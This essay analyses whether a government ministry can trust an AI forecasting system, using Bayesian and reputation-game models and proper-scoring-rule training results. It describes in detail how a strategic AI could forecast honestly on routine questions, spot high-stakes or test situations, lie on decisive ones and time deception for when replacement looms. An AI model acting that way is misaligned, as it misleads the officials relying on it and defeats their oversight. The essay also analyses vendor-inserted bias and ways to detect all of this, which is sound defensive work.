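Suppose the ministry's system is either honest or strategic. An honest system always reports its best estimate. A strategic one does so on routine questions but misreports when it cares about the decision that depends on its answer. By Bayes' rule,

odds of honesty after the record = odds before × (chance of the record if honest ÷ chance of the record if strategic).

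If strategic and non-strategic systems are equally skilled and both answer routine questions truthfully, they are equally likely to produce any given routine record. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the record doesn't change the odds that a system is strategic. A ministry that began with a 5% suspicion that its system is strategic should still have a 5% suspicion after 300 or even 30,000 excellent routine forecasts.

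The record does count against a system that lies carelessly. If a system lied on 1% of routine questions and every lie came to light, it would have only a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 questions undetected. A clean record would lower the probability that the ministry has such a system from one in 20 to about one in 390. But it would do nothing to rule out a system that lies only when the stakes are high.

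A 5% suspicion that a system is strategic matters much more for some forecasts than for others. Suppose strains like this one have a 10% chance of spreading on average. An honest system would put half of them at 4% and the rest at 16%, while a strategic system aiming to prevent vaccine orders would put them all at 4%. After a 4% forecast, the ministry should raise its suspicion to 9.5% and put the chance of spread at only 4.6%. But if the low forecast were 0.1% instead of 4%, the same reasoning would give about 1%, ten times the forecast. A small chance of dishonesty therefore limits how low a probability the ministry can accept, and a longer record of routine forecasts doesn't remove that limit.

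### When a reputation is worth spending

Economists have studied informants like this since the 1980s. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an informant whose motives are unknown. The informant becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and may at some point benefit from using that credibility to deceive.

A simplified example shows when a strategic system would gain by lying. Suppose the system advises a ministry, being believed on a routine decision is worth 1 unit to it, and after each decision there is a 95% chance that the ministry goes on using it. It can then expect to influence 19 more decisions. If a lie would certainly be discovered and end the ministry's trust, the system gains by lying only if the lie is worth more than 19 units. A routine decision is worth only 1, but a national vaccine order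 might be worth 50. A lie is therefore most likely on the most important question, where the gain is largest but the reputation at risk is the same as on any other.

Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, give a five-year example adapted from the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. Each year a board fills a post with either a safe candidate or a more able one. The able candidate is better for the board if he follows its policy and worse if he doesn't, and the board thinks the chance that he shares its aims is only one in three. For a single year, it would choose the safe candidate. Over five years, it does better to hire the able one, because even if he secretly disagrees, he follows the board's policy for the first three years. In the fourth year he is equally likely to follow or abandon it, and in the fifth he does what he wants.

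He waits because, in the third year, following his own policy would earn him 5 points over the remaining years, while staying in line earns him 6. After three perfect years, the board still thinks there is a one in three chance that he shares its aims, because he would have behaved the same way in either case. Salonen and Wiberg add that the board is better off not knowing, since the disguised candidate serves it better than the safe one would have. A strategic forecaster would likewise be useful to the ministry as long as it had a reputation to protect. If the forecaster could tell that the ministry was about to replace it, it would be in the same position as the candidate in his fifth year.

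Dishonest forecasts are usually hard to recognize afterwards, although both calculations assume that lies are easy to spot. Suppose a strategic system reports a 4% chance that a strain will spread when it privately puts the chance at 12%. If the strain spreads, a ministry that was 95% sure of the system's honesty should still be 86% sure, because events rated at 4% sometimes happen. If the strain doesn't spread, which is much more likely, the ministry should become very slightly more confident. If a lie has only a 10% chance of ending the ministry's trust, the system gains from any lie worth more than 1.9 units.

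*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to informants whose information is imperfect, such as company insiders and financial gurus. Because honest announcements are sometimes wrong too, the public has trouble telling which ones are dishonest. An opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

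A strategic informant can also rebuild its reputation. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a rule with two thresholds. A seller, for instance, might admit when its goods are poor until buyers' trust reaches 80%, then call everything good until trust falls below 60%, then tell the truth again. If a ministry noticed a suspicious forecast from its system and then saw a year of excellent ones, the good year would be weak evidence that the problem had gone away.

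A better reputation also makes each lie more effective. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) analyzes an adviser who may be biased towards one answer. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely, that the adviser's information is right 90% of the time, and that a biased adviser always says yes. If she says yes, a listener who thinks there is a 50% chance she is honest should raise his estimate that the answer is yes from 50% to 63%. If he is 90% sure she is honest, he should raise it to 83%.

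### Whether an AI system would behave this way

The argument from Sobel's model applies to an AI system only if the system cares about the decision, can recognize when its answer matters, and isn't deterred by what may happen to it later. The danger is therefore no more likely than the least likely of these conditions.

The first condition is the most doubtful. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI forecasters can be trusted in a way that prediction-market traders can't, because AIs "aren't after your money". That is reasonable as a claim about money, but leading AI forecasters are mostly general-purpose models that developers have trained on many other tasks, and that training may have left them with unintended preferences. Tournament results show no sign of such preferences, but tournaments would probably miss them if they affected only important decisions.

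It would be much easier for an AI to recognize when its forecast could affect a real decision. In a training set that Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues built from news events for *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), every question came with a prediction date, rules for deciding the outcome, a closing date and summaries of recent articles. A request from an official who pastes in a laboratory report and asks whether to order vaccine looks very different.

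Language models sometimes notice that they are being tested. In safety evaluations published by AI developers, models have remarked in their written reasoning that the situation looked like a test, and in some of these evaluations they behaved better when they noticed. The evaluations mostly looked for behavior such as deception or sabotage, not biased forecasts. They make the second condition plausible but provide little evidence about the first.

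Later penalties may not deter an AI system in the way they deter a human adviser. Developers replace models every few months, so a system that cared only about its own future influence would have little future influence to lose. A system that cared about its successors' influence might be more patient. It is hard to predict which preference would be more common, since both would be unintended results of training.

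### What training on a proper score does

Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting is the best strategy only for a forecaster whose sole goal is its score. Training could produce such a forecaster, or one that has other goals but reports honestly whenever it expects to be scored. Both would receive the same rewards during training.

Turtel and colleagues, who include Philip Tetlock, used this kind of training on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with 7,076 questions that resolved within 7 to 90 days. The model produced eight forecasts for each question. Training then made it more likely to produce the forecasts that scored better than the average of the eight, and less likely to produce the others. The reward depended only on the final probability, not on the reasoning.

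They repeated this with five strictly proper scoring rules: the log, Brier and spherical rules, and two from the beta family, which lets designers choose where on the probability scale errors count most. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near 50%. The table gives results on 965 questions kept out of training. Always answering with the base rate would earn a Brier score of 0.204 on these questions. Lower is better for both measures.

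| Rule used in training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

All five rules improved the model but left it with different patterns of error. Turtel and colleagues estimated how much of each improvement came from reducing bias, reducing random noise and making better use of information. The model trained on the Brier rule gained most from better use of information, while the one trained on the log rule was the least noisy. That difference would matter to a ministry that asks its question only once and so can't average out the noise. Turtel and colleagues trained the model only once with most of the rules, but they repeated the log and Brier versions three times and the contrast held.

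A strictly proper rule can also give very little incentive for honesty at the probabilities the ministry cares about. Under any such rule, a system that reports 4% for an event with a 12% chance has a worse expected score than if it had reported 12%. But when the Brier and Beta(8,8) rules are scaled to have the same worst score, the expected penalty is well over a thousand times smaller under Beta(8,8). Training with Beta(8,8) would barely correct such an error, whether accidental or deliberate.

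Turtel and colleagues show that training on a proper score can reduce ordinary errors, but they didn't test for deliberate misreporting. Such training would also discourage a system from shading its routine forecasts. Whether the system would report honestly on unusual questions depends on what it has learned. There is some reason to expect it would, because "report the estimate" is a simpler rule to learn than "report the estimate unless the answer decides something important". But a general-purpose model starts the training with many other habits, so it may not learn the simpler rule.

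### An AI that only predicts

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors went further, proposing an AI that would build explanations of the world and answer questions with probabilities, without having goals of its own. A system trained only to predict would not need to have a stake in whether the ministry orders vaccine, so it would have no reason to report 4% if its estimate was 12%.

One objection is that training on outcomes can reward forecasts that bring about what they predict, as in the bank run example. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by training their model on events that had already resolved, which its forecasts could not affect. But the problem would return if a developer later trained the system on the outcomes of the ministry's own decisions.

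Another objection is that good prediction requires a system to choose what to look up, what to calculate and when to stop, and training it to make these choices well may teach it to pursue goals. Current systems are already far from Bengio's design. When Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system about the future of the common cold, it launched three subordinate AI agents and read 16 websites in its first two minutes. Agents that search the web do not necessarily have goals involving vaccine orders, but their developers can't claim that the agents only predict.

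The ministry would also face the original difficulty in checking the claim, because a system with no interest in outcomes could have the same track record as one that hides its interest. Evidence for Bengio's design has to come from how its developers built and trained it, and perhaps from examining its internal workings.

### When the owner has the stake

An AI's forecasts can be dishonest even if the AI has no aims of its own. An Astral Codex Ten essay says AIs aren't trying to cheat their users, but warns that a technology company might be biased, or that governments might impose political bias on the AIs in their countries. Developers trying to be neutral could also let bias in through the training data.

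A vendor with shares in a vaccine manufacturer could add one instruction telling its system to give certain sources more weight on vaccine questions. The system wouldn't have to care about the decision or recognize a test, because a person would have done both. The vendor has the same kind of motive as the financial adviser in one of Morris's examples, who may be trying to get rid of surplus stock.

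The bias would barely affect the overall record. Suppose the vendor's system has 300 resolved forecasts, and on five questions about outbreaks it forecast 4% when its unbiased estimate was 12%. If 12% was right, this worsens its expected average Brier score by about 0.0001. Looking at those five questions separately wouldn't help much either, because there is a 53% chance that none of the five events happened.

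Comparing answers works better, and it doesn't require waiting for outcomes. Lukas Finnveden suggests in an essay for Forethought that independent evaluators ask an AI similar questions that differ in whether they touch on its developer's commercial interests, and look for changes in tone, evasiveness or sources. A ministry could send the system the same file about two vaccines twice, with the manufacturers' names swapped the second time, and see whether the probabilities changed. Some difference might be legitimate, since one manufacturer may have a better safety record, so the ministry would need to compare several systems or remove the names.

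Finnveden also suggests a law against paying other companies to make their AIs more favorable to the payer. The law would not cover a vendor that favored its own investments.

### Making a lie harder to tell or easier to catch

A second system helps if it has no reason to share the first one's bias. If two vendors each have a 5% chance of biasing a forecast against ordering vaccine, and their motives are unrelated, the chance that both do is 0.25%. Two copies of one model wouldn't give this protection. Finnveden proposes that groups with different political affiliations each train truth-seeking AIs and see whether the answers converge. Astral Codex Ten would use prediction markets, where biased AIs should lose money to better ones. Markets work well for elections, but outbreaks are rare and settle few bets, and a vendor with a large enough contract at stake could afford to lose them.

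The ministry can also make the important question harder to recognize by mixing it with decoys. The strategic system described earlier would gain 50 from influencing the vaccine order and expects to lose 1.9 by lying. If only one in a hundred questions that look like the vaccine order is real, a lie on any of them gains 0.5 on average, so the system does better to be honest. If one in twenty is real, a lie gains 2.5 on average, and the system does better to lie. In this example, the ministry needs the real question to be one among at least 27. The decoys also have to be questions on which lies have a reasonable chance of being detected.

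Good decoys would be hard to make, because a system that searches the news can find out which outbreak is real, and invented laboratory reports may contradict what it finds. The ministry could use genuine outbreaks in other countries as decoys, or submit its own question through an intermediary so that the system can't tell whether a government or a student is asking. Using an intermediary takes little effort, but it doesn't hide the question's importance if an outbreak is already in the headlines.

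A third approach is to examine the reasons for the forecast. FutureSearch's system cited 212 sources for its answer about colds. If it misrepresented ten of them, an official who checked thirty at random would have a 79% chance of finding at least one of the ten. But a system could describe all 212 accurately and still leave out the laboratory result that mattered most. An official would be more likely to notice the gap if a second system, or the epidemiologist, had to argue for a higher probability.

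People can also be too suspicious of advisers. In Morris's model, an honest adviser wants people to keep listening to her, and she knows that a biased adviser would always say yes. Saying yes therefore damages her reputation even when it turns out to be right. If she cares enough about being heard later, she says no against her own evidence, and in the extreme case her advice conveys nothing at all. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which concerns people delegating to AI, cites related work by the economist Bengt Holmström in which an adviser's concern for her career can help or harm the person she advises, depending on how well their interests match. If the ministry suspected ties to manufacturers and dropped every system that recommended a large order, it would keep only the systems that gave low forecasts, and developers would learn to supply low forecasts.

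None of these checks is much use if officials can't tell good advice from bad, and Finnveden's test with deliberately misleading AIs measures whether they can. A ministry could run it on past outbreaks that its officials don't know about. One group would forecast without help, another with an honest system, and a third with a version that a separate team had told to mislead them subtly. If the third group did worse than the first, reading the system's reasoning would not have protected the officials. Finnveden would then distrust even short-range forecasts if the situation is recognizably rare and important, as the ministry's is. A good result would be less conclusive, because a more capable system might mislead people in ways the team had not thought of.
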